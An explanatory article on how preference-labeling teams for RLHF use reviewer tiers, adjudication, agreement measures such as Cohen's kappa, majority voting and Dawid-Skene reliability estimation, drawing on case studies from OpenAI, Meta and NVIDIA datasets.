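# Reviewer Tiers, Adjudication and Calibration Sessions in Preference Labeling Teams

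## Preference comparisons and the people who check them

Preference labeling means comparing two or more responses from an AI model and recording which is better. Companies that build AI assistants pay for these labels in bulk and train their models on them. Labelers make the first judgment. Many companies also have reviewers (team leads, quality staff or researchers) who check samples of finished labels, settle disputes and send corrections back to the labelers. Each stage of checking is a review layer. People who run these projects disagree about whether review layers are a good way to improve labels, partly because preference judgments are an unusual thing to review.

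### What a labeler sees

In a preference comparison, a labeler has to pick between two responses to the same prompt. Lambert's lecture on training language models, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, gives the example of a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, sent to two models in February 2025. One model returned neat rhyming couplets about a small bowl and a hopeful fish, and the other returned looser verse that mentions the goldfish's "three seconds of memory".

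Some teams have labelers answer on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and others leave out the tie to force a choice. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an open dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, used six grades, from the first response being much better to the second being much better. Labelers could choose a seventh option if neither response was valid, and they also wrote a reason of 10 to 50 words. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, with a ranking of four yielding six pairs.

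Most of this detail disappears before training, because almost everyone reduces the labeler's answer to one chosen and one rejected response. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that both responses may be wrong, in which case the label records only which was less wrong.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Nobody can label every response an assistant will ever write, so developers train a second model to predict the labelers' choices. This reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, $r$. The usual training objective, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, turns the gap between two such numbers into a probability:

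$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When the reward model scores two answers equally, it gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scored answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the labelers' actual choices more probable. Each label pushes on the gap between the scores in proportion to the probability the model had given the other answer. If the model already scores A two points above B, a label for A widens the gap with a strength of 0.12, while a label for B narrows it with a strength of 0.88. A mistaken label on an easy comparison like this one therefore pushes about seven times as hard as a correct one. On a close comparison, the two push about equally.

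The developer then has the assistant write new responses, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the assistant toward higher scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs, but they need the same labels. Meta collected over a million comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023).

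### Why one label is common

At those volumes, most teams have collected one judgment per comparison. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives cost as the reason. One dataset in *ResponseRank* had four labels per comparison, and Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) drew one at random to imitate typical practice. In *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, a comparison took about ten minutes. At that speed, labeling 10,000 comparisons a second time would take nearly 1,700 hours.

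Wang and colleagues were an exception, requiring three to five labels for every comparison. A cheaper compromise is to duplicate a small part of the work. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), OpenAI generally gave about 5% of tasks to ten labelers each, which was enough to measure how far they agreed. The other 95% depend on one person's judgment and any later checking.

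### Where human preference data stands in 2026

Developers no longer rely on human comparisons alone. When a program can check the answer, they now mostly use one. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes rewards from rules or verifiers as the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises making a task checkable whenever possible, since a program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run. For open-ended work, developers can also use AI judges. In one popular arrangement, outlined in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a language model scores each item on a list of explicit quality criteria.

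Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known, and that many newcomers use no human data. The large developers still buy it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that catalogues company policies, lists "preference selection" among the jobs it gives to workers on data platforms. Human labelers are probably left more and more with judgments that no program can check, such as whether a story is engaging, and these are also the hardest to audit.

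### One comparison on its way through the layers

Take the goldfish poems again. The dispute below is invented, but real projects use each of the steps.

A contractor hired through a labeling vendor reads both poems and picks the looser one for its imagery. The label joins a batch, a set of labels that the vendor delivers together. Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth around $500,000, as about six weeks of weekly batches, with a larger share of the early batches thrown away.

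If the budget allows, a second labeler judges the same pair without seeing the first answer. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of sentiment in online comments rather than preferences, two people labeled every comment and only their disagreements went to a senior validator. A project that collects one label per pair has no disagreements to review, so the goldfish comparison reaches a reviewer only if the labeler asks for help, something about the labeler's work looks odd, or an audit (a check on a sample of finished labels) happens to include it.

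The auditor is usually a team lead or a member of the vendor's quality staff. In the Polish project *PLLuM* (2025), senior "super-annotators" spot-checked every batch for problems such as too many ties or a tired labeler. Vendors sometimes have more than one level of these roles. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025), on marking personal data in text, describes a quality team with quality managers above it. The customer's researchers may do the last check, as in *Safe RLHF* (2023), where each batch went from the crowdworker to the vendor's quality team and then to the researchers, who checked a sample and could send the batch back.

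Suppose the auditor objects to the label because the guidelines require labelers to mark down factual errors, and the three-second memory of goldfish is a myth. The labeler answers that the line reads "they say", and that a poem makes no factual claims anyway. Someone now has to adjudicate, or settle the comparison by a ruling or by discussion. In the sentiment project, hard cases went to a small panel. In *Safe RLHF*, the vendor's quality team collected ambiguous cases and took them to the researchers in meetings, sometimes daily. In a shared chat room, OpenAI's researchers answered InstructGPT labelers' questions about edge cases.

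If the researcher sides with the auditor, the label flips to the rhyming poem and the labeler gets a correction, ideally with a reason. In *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset of safety labels, the project leads sent brief explanations with their corrections and kept a regularly updated sheet of frequent questions. The goldfish ruling might also become a new guideline that popular myths count as errors, even in verse. Every labeler would apply it from then on, but earlier labels would still follow the old standard unless somebody reopened them.

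Few projects have all of these steps, and small teams often give several of them to one person. It is also hard to know what is typical, especially in commercial work, where contracts are even more opaque than published papers. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 2,667 labeling tasks in 1,603 language-research papers and found that the papers often left out the agreement values and how disagreements were settled.

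### What counts as an error

An auditor can check a sum by working it out, but most preference comparisons have no answer key. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that two reasonable people may disagree about a preference, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) goes further, saying that correct labels for such data often don't exist.

Senior reviewers disagree with one another too. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers compared summaries themselves and agreed with one another 73% of the time, while their labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. The margins of error are too wide to conclude that the labelers were better, but a reviewer on that project could have rejected a quarter of the labels through ordinary disagreement alone. The researchers' agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, and reached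 about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may have revealed missed flaws, or people may simply have persuaded one another, and the figure is consistent with both.

When a reviewer marks a label as an error, it can be one of three kinds. The labeler may have slipped, by clicking the wrong button or skipping a paragraph, and would change the answer on a second look. The labeler may have breached the guidelines, in which case the two of them have a written rule to argue over. Or the guidelines may not cover the case, and the labeler chose something other than what the researcher wanted. Before the ruling, the goldfish label was either a breach or a difference in taste, depending on how one read the rule about facts.

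Whether a labeler's disagreement with the researcher counts as an error depends on the labeler's role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Labelers may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule them freely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes its model as aligned to the researchers' preferences through the instructions they wrote. Labelers may instead supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority of their own, as a representative group entitled to a say in how the system behaves. If labelers were hired to report a community's taste or to exercise that authority, a researcher who overrules them discards what they were hired to provide.

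Coyne adds that instructions often leave the role unstated. A labeler told to favor "helpful, truthful, and harmless" responses cannot tell whose idea of harmless to apply. Some of what auditors count as labeler error may come from this gap in the instructions, and they cannot tell how much from a single error rate.

### Agreement rate and kappa

Without an answer key, teams measure the agreement rate, which is the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same response. Teams also need a rule for ties. *WebGPT* counted half an agreement when one person chose a response and the other marked a tie.

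The trouble with the raw rate is that people agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate, and $p_e$ is the agreement rate expected if each person chose each option as often as before but without looking at the content. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a labeler and a reviewer both judge 100 comparisons:

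| | Reviewer picks first response | Reviewer picks second response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Labeler picks first response** | 37 | 13 |
| **Labeler picks second response** | 13 | 37 |

The two people agree on 74 of the 100 comparisons. Each picks the first response half the time, so expected chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.48. If the newer model's response always came first and both people picked it 80 times out of 100, expected chance agreement would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the same 74 agreements would give a kappa of only 0.19.

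The correction also makes different tasks comparable. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers picked the best of four responses and agreed about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. In the later summarization work, agreement was 73% on a choice between two, where random guessing would give 50%. After the correction, both rates come to roughly 0.46.

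Kappa still depends on which labels go into it. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for a weighted kappa, which penalizes wide disagreements more than narrow ones. They calculated it after keeping only the three labels per comparison that agreed best and dropping comparisons where even those three were far apart, so it measures agreement among the remaining labels rather than all the labels collected. No version of kappa measures whether the labels people agree on are correct.

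Four views on how to get good labels follow: have senior people review the labelers' work, buy more independent labels, keep the disagreement in the data, or have AI models do the reviewing. The views differ on how many labels an audit must check, whether the reviewer should see the first label, and whether a ruling is better than a vote. They also differ on whether meetings and feedback change how people label, and whether a review layer is worth more than another label at the same price.

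## The case for senior review

People who favor senior review argue that labels should follow the developer's standard for how the assistant should behave, because the reward model will learn whatever standard the labels follow. The people who set that standard know it best, but there are too few of them to label everything, so they have to hire others and teach them to judge as they would. OpenAI's researchers described this situation in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They defined the task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they hired labelers because they had limited time to do the comparisons.

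On this view, a label is wrong if the researcher, after a careful look, would have chosen the other response. Two labelers can therefore agree and both be wrong. If a whole team shares a mistaken idea of the task, buying more labels from them only makes the wrong answer look more certain. OpenAI seems to have run into this problem in 2019.

### OpenAI's first summaries

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, OpenAI bought labels from Scale AI. Labelers picked the best of four texts. In one task, the texts were continuations of a book passage, and labelers were meant to pick the most cheerful one. In another, the texts were summaries of a Reddit post. OpenAI explained each task with short written instructions and some example comparisons.

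Scale already had a review system. It taught the task to a few trusted labelers, collected comparisons on which several of them agreed, and hid these in the freelancers' work as a test. Freelancers who did badly on the test lost the job. Scale sometimes checked against a small number of labels from OpenAI's researchers, but the system mostly measured whether freelancers agreed with the trusted labelers. If the trusted labelers had misunderstood what OpenAI wanted, the test would have spread their misunderstanding to the freelancers.

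Afterwards, two of the researchers labeled 100 comparisons per task that Scale's labelers had already answered. On the summaries, the researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time, the labelers agreed with one another 46% of the time, and the researchers agreed with the labelers only 38% of the time.

The order was reversed on the cheerful continuations, where labelers agreed with one another 38% of the time and with the researchers 44% of the time. We would expect this pattern from ordinary carelessness, since two careless judges should match each other less often than either matches a careful one. On the summaries, the labelers seem to have shared a standard of their own. The figures involving researchers have margins of about five points, so the ordering is only suggestive, but the gap between 61% and 38% is too large to attribute to chance.

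The trained models fit this reading. The model that wrote cheerful continuations worked well with only 5,000 comparisons. The summarizer, trained on 60,000, mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, and they even preferred the first three sentences of the post to a human-written summary. The researchers suspected that some labelers were mainly checking for copying, which is a fast way to confirm that a summary is accurate.

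The researchers named data quality as the project's limiting factor. They also blamed their collection method, which fed labels into training almost as soon as they arrived. By the time anyone spotted a poor labeler, the reward model might already have learned from that labeler's work, and the researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after training had finished.

The instructions were partly at fault, because they told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but never mentioned copying. Adding a sentence about copying might have fixed much of the problem without any reviewers. But someone who knew what OpenAI wanted had to read the labels to discover the omission.

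### Close supervision in 2020

OpenAI's next summarization project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, was a direct response. The researchers first did many comparisons themselves, alongside a few hired labelers, and discussed their disagreements before drafting instructions for other labelers. New labelers then did paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

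Once the main work started, other labelers also judged between 10% and 20% of each labeler's comparisons. OpenAI used the overlap to estimate how reliable each person was and to show labelers where they had disagreed. The researchers occasionally labeled comparisons too, and compared each labeler's judgments with their own. Labelers could raise hard cases in a shared chat room or at office hours, and some had video calls with a researcher about particular disagreements. OpenAI fired the weakest performers and kept the good ones for the whole project.

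The table compares the two projects. The corrected columns adjust for chance in the same way as kappa.

| Who is compared | 2019, best of four | Corrected | 2020, better of two | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Two labelers | 46% | 0.28 | 72% | 0.44 |
| A researcher and a labeler | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |

Researchers agreed with one another about as much as before, but their agreement with labelers roughly tripled. The 77% is slightly high because it comes from the subset of comparisons that the researchers had labeled most. Across all the training data, OpenAI reported 73%, or 0.46 after correction, which is still far above 0.17. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

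Supervision probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. OpenAI had also switched to collecting labels in large batches, built its own labeling website and recruited from two more places. It paid labelers by the hour regardless of output, which gave them one less reason to rely on quick checks like looking for copied sentences. Labelers had to write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post. The 2020 figures also leave out comparisons that either person called a tie, which makes agreement more likely. Nobody tested these changes separately.

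One result from the same project complicates the case for review. Dropping the labelers who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model, even though it should have if agreement measures quality. Dropping the labels that people were least confident about made the model worse. The dropped labelers had already passed a screening test, so perhaps none of them was bad enough to do harm, and a reward model can average out a fair amount of random error if it has enough data. Taking the two projects together, I think whatever supervision contributed more likely came from changing how people labeled than from discarding labels.

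Supporters of review optimistically interpret the 95% agreement that researchers reached after discussion as evidence that a common standard exists and that discussion brings it out.

### Adding layers when researchers run out of time

Office hours with the researchers don't scale to a team that labels all year, so larger projects have intermediate reviewers check the labels. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually complete version of this system. The project built a Chinese preference dataset and a benchmark for reward models, partly at the social media company Xiaohongshu. Its 29 full-time labelers each ranked about 40 sets of three responses a day, or one set every 12 minutes.

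Two labelers judge each prompt without seeing each other's answers, and the project requires them to agree 90% of the time. When they differ, they discuss the case and must argue from the guidelines rather than personal judgment. If they still disagree seriously, the case goes to the data delivery team, then to the data operations team, and finally to the algorithm developers.

The finished labels then go through a second set of checks. The delivery team verifies 30% of them, the operations team independently verifies 30%, and the research team validates the result. If the two samples are drawn independently, about half of the labels get at least one of these two checks and 9% get both. A later team can reject work that an earlier team approved, which gives the earlier reviewers a reason to check carefully. The teams also test the reviewers themselves by planting items with agreed answers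 among their tasks.

Even this process left contradictions, such as one response beating a second, the second beating a third, and the third beating the first. Between 20% and 22% of the human judgments conflicted with the final ranking. Wen and colleagues resolved these loops with an algorithm that treats the responses involved as equally good, rather than having a senior person decide.

The labels seem to have been good. A reward model trained on about 38,000 of the human comparisons scored 85% on the public-prompt half of the benchmark, against 78% for one trained on about 332,000 comparisons labeled by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The benchmark used the same labeling protocol as the human comparisons, which favored the human-trained model, but that model also won on RewardBench, a separate English benchmark, by 90% to 82%. When the team filtered the GPT-4o labels with a reward model trained on the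 human labels, and corrected for response length, a model trained on the larger set scored 92% on RewardBench. This suggests that a small, carefully checked set of labels can be used to improve a much larger one.

None of this shows what the layers contributed, because Wen and colleagues report no comparison with human labels that skipped some layers. Such comparisons are rare partly because, as *Users as Annotators* points out, the effect of label quality on the finished model is hard to measure.

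### Reviews by the vendor

Customers can also leave most of the reviewing to the vendor. *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used about 200 labelers from Scale AI to rate single responses from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Labelers took a training course that ended with a test of 35 sample responses. Scale gave every annotation at least two human reviews, and NVIDIA's researchers then checked the delivered annotations themselves.

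The follow-up, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), kept the two human reviews but changed much of the rest. At least three labelers rated each response instead of one, and two more rated it if the first three ratings were far apart. Each labeler rated both responses to a prompt one after the other. The researchers and Scale also worked through unclear points in the guidelines, such as how to judge helpfulness when the prompt is confusing. They excluded about half of all annotations.

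Agreement on helpfulness, measured by a weighted kappa, rose from 0.465 in the first collection to 0.706 after these improvements and 0.791 after a final round of filtering. It is hard to tell how much of this increase came from better judgment, because the team also filtered the ratings, as NVIDIA later did for HelpSteer3-Preference. The team kept only the three ratings per sample that agreed best, removed labelers who often disagreed with others, and finally dropped about 10% of the samples, whose ratings were too far apart.

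In a rough comparison of the two datasets, the same base model, trained as a reward model, scored 66.1% on RewardBench with the first and 88.8% with the second, even though the second was smaller. Scale had reviewed every annotation at least twice in both, so the number of reviews can't explain the difference. It may come from the second dataset's extra labelers, its clearer guidelines, or the stronger models that wrote its responses. At the least, two reviews per annotation were not enough to make the first dataset good for training a reward model.

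### Review at Meta

Meta applied its own standard before labeling began by giving candidates for work on Llama 2 four tests. In one, candidates graded and ranked answers to 31 questions, and they had to match the existing judgments of Meta's team on at least 27 of them, or 87%. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time on summaries, so Meta presumably chose clearer cases than labelers typically compare.

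Experienced content managers then reviewed annotations and approved the ones that Meta would use. They could fix small problems themselves, and they returned annotations that needed major changes, along with written feedback. Their criteria included grammar and consistency with the earlier conversation, which are better suited to judging labelers' written answers than their choices between two responses. Meta had a practical reason to check annotations, since it found that data from different vendors led to markedly different model performance.

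Strict review can also make a dataset worse. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a filter that kept only the code examples to which earlier versions of Llama 3 gave full marks for correctness and style. Performance on benchmarks fell at first, mainly because the filter removed too many difficult prompts, and Meta's team had to revise some of the hardest answers until they passed. These reviewers were models and the examples were not preference labels, but human reviewers who discard whatever they dispute could easily make the same mistake, since people disagree most about hard comparisons. Excluding half of the annotations, as in HelpSteer2, carries that risk.

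### Writing the standard down first

Several recent projects have senior people do more of their work before labeling begins. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), people with legal training first wrote criteria for a sound answer to each question. A program or a language model scored the responses, and the team selected pairs with a clear gap in score. A human labeler then checked each pair against the criteria, and the team kept the pairs where the labeler agreed with the automatic result. Written criteria are easier to inspect than a standard that exists only in a researcher's head. However, the method favors comparisons with a clear winner, so it helps less with close ones.

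*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a labeling platform where labelers see reference notes and score each response separately on minimum requirements, such as safety and factual support, before comparing the responses as a whole. This keeps firm rules apart from general preference, so a reviewer can correct a labeler's scores on the minimum requirements without changing the labeler's overall preference.

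Written criteria don't eliminate disagreement. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), every comparison came with its own explicit criterion, and the labelers were a small group of PhD students. The team threw out 23% of the samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the labelers could not agree on which response was better.

Some teams still use the simple arrangement of several labelers under one senior checker. For *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), five people divided up 2,830 cases and wrote notes on any response they found unsatisfactory. A final checker managed the revisions and, after two rounds, confirmed that every response met the standard. This perfect result is weak evidence of quality because the person who confirmed it was also in charge of the corrections.

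### Ladders at the vendors

Commercial labeling companies rank their raters too. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, a blog post, quotes a September 2025 report on GlobalLogic, one of the main contractors that supply Google with people to rate AI output, which divides its workers into "generalist raters" and "super raters". In the same report, Adio Dinika of the Distributed AI Research Institute calls AI "a pyramid scheme of human labor", with the raters on its middle rung.

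A higher title doesn't necessarily mean a reviewing job, and the link between the ratings and model training is uncertain. Google told the newspaper that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work and do not directly affect its models.

Senior review also depends on sending an item to somebody who can judge it, which doesn't always happen. Android Authority, following a December 2024 TechCrunch story, reported that people rating Google's Gemini had new instructions to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" when a prompt was outside their expertise, and to add a note that they lacked the knowledge. Google replied that raters do many kinds of work and do not solely review answers for content. Such a note would be useful if the item then went to a specialist. Otherwise, a reviewer with the same gaps could only confirm that the labeler had followed the instructions.

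### Whose standard?

Critics object that these review procedures enforce the taste of a small group. The more closely labelers follow the researchers, the less their answers reveal about what anyone else would prefer. OpenAI's own summarization team wrote that labelers should include members of the groups a model will affect, at least on tasks where people disagree about what the model should do. A project that hires a varied group and then keeps only those who agree with the researchers loses some of the benefit of that variety.

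People who run such projects often concede part of this. Wen and colleagues warn that their particular group of labelers may have biased the preferences. Wang and colleagues left moderate disagreements in HelpSteer2 because some reflect individual preference rather than a misunderstanding of the task. Meta thoroughly checked the quality of the human evaluations in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* but still cautioned that they could reflect the raters' biases. In the 2019 project, OpenAI's researchers routinely judged their models' output themselves because they trusted themselves to be honest, but they felt uneasy about publishing the results.

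Defenders of senior review reply that a developer has to choose a standard, because a reward model's single score always reflects somebody's idea of a good answer. If the developer doesn't choose, the standard depends on whom the vendor happened to recruit and what shortcuts the pay encouraged. In 2019 this seems to have produced a preference for copied sentences, which nobody at OpenAI had asked for. A developer can at least write its standard down so that outsiders can criticize it.

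The reply works well where the developer has a definite position, such as on factual errors or dangerous advice, but it is weaker on matters of taste. In the goldfish poems dispute, a researcher can defend a rule against popular myths, but a researcher who simply likes rhyme has no more authority than a labeler who doesn't. A developer could also decide that the standard for poems is whatever most readers enjoy. Reviewers would then check that the labeler had read both poems carefully, but would not overrule the choice between them.

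## The case for more independent labels

Reviewers make mistakes, as labelers do. When OpenAI's researchers compared the same summaries, they agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so a researcher who overrules a labeler will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Supporters of independent labels would rather ask several people of equal standing, keep them from seeing one another's answers, and settle the comparison by a fixed rule such as a majority vote. If the labelers' mistakes are random, most of them cancel out.

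*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) was an early demonstration that the combined labels of several non-experts can match an expert's. Snow and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label items that experts had already labeled, with ten workers per item. One task was to rate the emotions in news headlines. On average, the combined ratings of four workers matched the other experts' ratings as closely as a single expert's did. Anger took two workers and surprise took nine, but ten were not enough for fear.

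In another task, workers chose which sense of the word "president" applied. The majority vote differed from the expert label in only one of 177 cases. In that case, an expert had mistakenly marked the president of Egypt as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers voted against that label.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose each labeler picks the right response with probability $a$, and one labeler's mistakes tell us nothing about another's. A majority of three is right if all three are right, which has probability $a^3$, or if exactly two are. There are three ways to choose the one who is wrong, each with probability $a^2(1-a)$, so the total is

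$$a^3 + 3a^2(1-a) = a^2(3-2a)$$

| One labeler | Majority of three | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 55% | 57.5% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 64.8% | 4.8 |
| 70% | 78.4% | 8.4 |
| 80% | 89.6% | 9.6 |
| 90% | 97.2% | 7.2 |

The gain from using the majority vote of three labelers instead of one labeler peaks at just under 10 points, when a single labeler is right about 79% of the time. The gain is small when accuracy is near 50%, as it is on the closest comparisons. If labelers are right only 55% of the time, it takes a panel of around 70 to reach 80%. Below 50%, voting lowers accuracy. Three labelers who are each right 40% of the time produce a majority that is right 35% of the time.

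The general result is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the group's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* warns that votes aren't necessarily independent just because the voters never talk. People who have seen the same evidence or learned the same method tend to make the same mistakes. Labelers on one project share instructions, training and a pay scheme, which gives them many ways to make the same mistakes.

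In the extreme case, all the labelers answer the same 80% of comparisons correctly and fall for the same flaw in the rest. A majority vote is then no more accurate than a single labeler, however many people vote. Because the labelers agree perfectly, their agreement rate doesn't reveal the shared errors. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), describe a milder version from a project on marking names in text, where annotators tended to miss the same hard names. OpenAI's 2019 labelers may have been another case, since they seem to have shared a liking for copied sentences.

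Uneven difficulty has a similar effect. Suppose labelers are right 95% of the time on the easiest 70% of comparisons, but only 45% of the time on the other 30%, perhaps because the worse response is more confidently written. Their average is still 80%, but a majority of three is right 82% of the time, rather than the 90% in the table, and a majority of five does slightly worse than a majority of three. As the number of labelers grows, accuracy falls toward 70%, because the majority eventually gets nearly all the hard comparisons wrong.

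### Three labels at OpenAI

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* includes a small test of the idea on real preference data. On comparisons that enough people had labeled, a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, while the most common answer among three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time.

Five points may look like a poor return on two extra labels. But the researchers made mistakes too, so even a perfect label would sometimes have disagreed with them. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Assume that every comparison has a right answer, that all comparisons are equally hard, and that people's mistakes are independent. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right with probability $r$, then

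$$r^2 + (1-r)^2 = 0.73$$

which gives $r \approx 0.84$. A labeler who is right with probability $l$ agrees with a researcher with probability $rl + (1-r)(1-l)$. Setting this to 0.72 gives $l \approx 0.82$. By the majority formula, three such labelers are right about 92% of the time. Their majority should therefore agree with a researcher

$$0.918 \times 0.839 + 0.082 \times 0.161 \approx 0.78$$

or 78% of the time, close to the 77% that OpenAI saw. A perfect label would have reached only 84%. On these assumptions, two extra labels cut the error rate from about 18% to 8%, and three labelers voting together were more accurate than a researcher working alone.

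The inputs come from different subsets of the data. The 73% is from comparisons between summaries by a single model, and its margin of error is four points. Varying the 73% within that margin only moves the prediction between 77% and 79%.

The assumptions are a bigger worry, but labelers' answers must have carried some information even on the contested comparisons, because agreement rose when a majority was taken. If instead 44% of the comparisons had been obvious to everybody and people had flipped a coin on the rest, any two people would still have agreed 72% of the time, but taking a majority would not have raised agreement, because the majority of several coin flips is as random as a single flip.

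The calculation can't reveal mistakes that labelers and researchers share. The researchers had also trained and corrected these labelers, so the result is good evidence that voting removes scatter around a standard the labelers had already been taught.

### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote gives a careless labeler as much weight as a careful one. If we knew each labeler's accuracy $a$, and their errors were independent, the best weight for a vote between two equally likely answers would be $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. With these weights, one labeler who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are each right 60% of the time. Snow and colleagues estimated a version of these weights from items with expert labels. Compared with a plain vote, the weights raised accuracy by an average of four points on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

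Most preference projects have no answer key to estimate accuracy from. Medical records pose the same problem when several doctors take a patient's history and nobody knows the truth. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the answers and the error rates together. For preference comparisons, the method goes like this:

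1. Make a first guess at each answer from the raw votes. If two of three labelers chose the first response, give it a probability of two thirds.
2. Treat these probabilities as the truth and work out each labeler's error rates: how often the labeler picks the second response when the first is better, and how often the reverse. Work out how common each answer is as well.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, using the new error rates.
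4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The third step uses Bayes's rule. If $\pi_t$ is the share of comparisons whose true answer is $t$, and labeler $j$ gives the answer $v_j$, then

$$P(t \mid \text{votes}) \propto \pi_t \prod_j P(v_j \mid t, \text{labeler } j)$$

Passonneau and Carpenter work through an example in which the method overturns a majority. Two labelers vote for answer 1 and a third votes for answer 2:

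| | Picks 1 when 1 is right | Picks 1 when 2 is right | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labeler A | 75% | 40% | 1 |
| Labeler B | 65% | 30% | 1 |
| Labeler C | 90% | 20% | 2 |

If answer 1 is right, the probability of these three votes is 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.049. If answer 2 is right, it is 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.096. If each answer is right equally often, answer 2 has a 66% probability of being right, even though it lost the vote. In the original example, answer 2 is right in 80% of cases, which raises the probability to 89%.

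Separate rates for the two kinds of error are useful because a labeler may be biased rather than careless. If a labeler picks the first response 90% of the time regardless of what the two responses contain, their votes cancel out of the calculation.

The method needs comparisons that more than one labeler has judged, so it can't be used on a project that buys one label per comparison. It also scores labelers only by how well they agree with the rest of the group. If most of them share a mistake, the ones who avoid it look unreliable. On OpenAI's 2019 summaries, it would probably have given the least weight to labelers who judged as the researchers did.

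### How much the estimates help

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared ways of combining three, five or seven simulated votes. Dawid and Skene's method beat a majority vote by six to seven points, or by about three when none of the simulated annotators was adversarial. But the simulation drew the votes independently, as the method requires, and real labelers' votes are less independent.

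On real data, the gain depends on how many bad labelers remain. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, added a reliability $\beta$ for each labeler to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(r_A - r_B)}}$$

An ideal labeler has a $\beta$ of 1, someone who guesses has 0, and someone who deliberately picks the worse item has −1. Shejole and colleagues tested the model on about 250,000 judgments of which of two faces was older, using the people's real ages as the answer key. Estimating reliability raised accuracy only from 79.01% to 79.21%, but the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. When the team added artificial spammers, up to 44% of the workforce, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model deteriorated sharply, while the models with reliability estimates deteriorated much less. Reliability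 estimates seem to serve much the same purpose as a screening test, so a team that already screens its labelers has less to gain from them.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid and Skene's approach to preference data for language models. One of their datasets, MultiPref, had 10,461 comparisons by 227 labelers. They allowed three true answers: the first response, the second, or a tie. The method identified 29% of comparisons as ties, against 12% when the labels were averaged equally. They dropped the ties from training and gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable labelers agreed. A version of Llama 3 trained on the result scored 46.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, against 43.7% with equal averaging.

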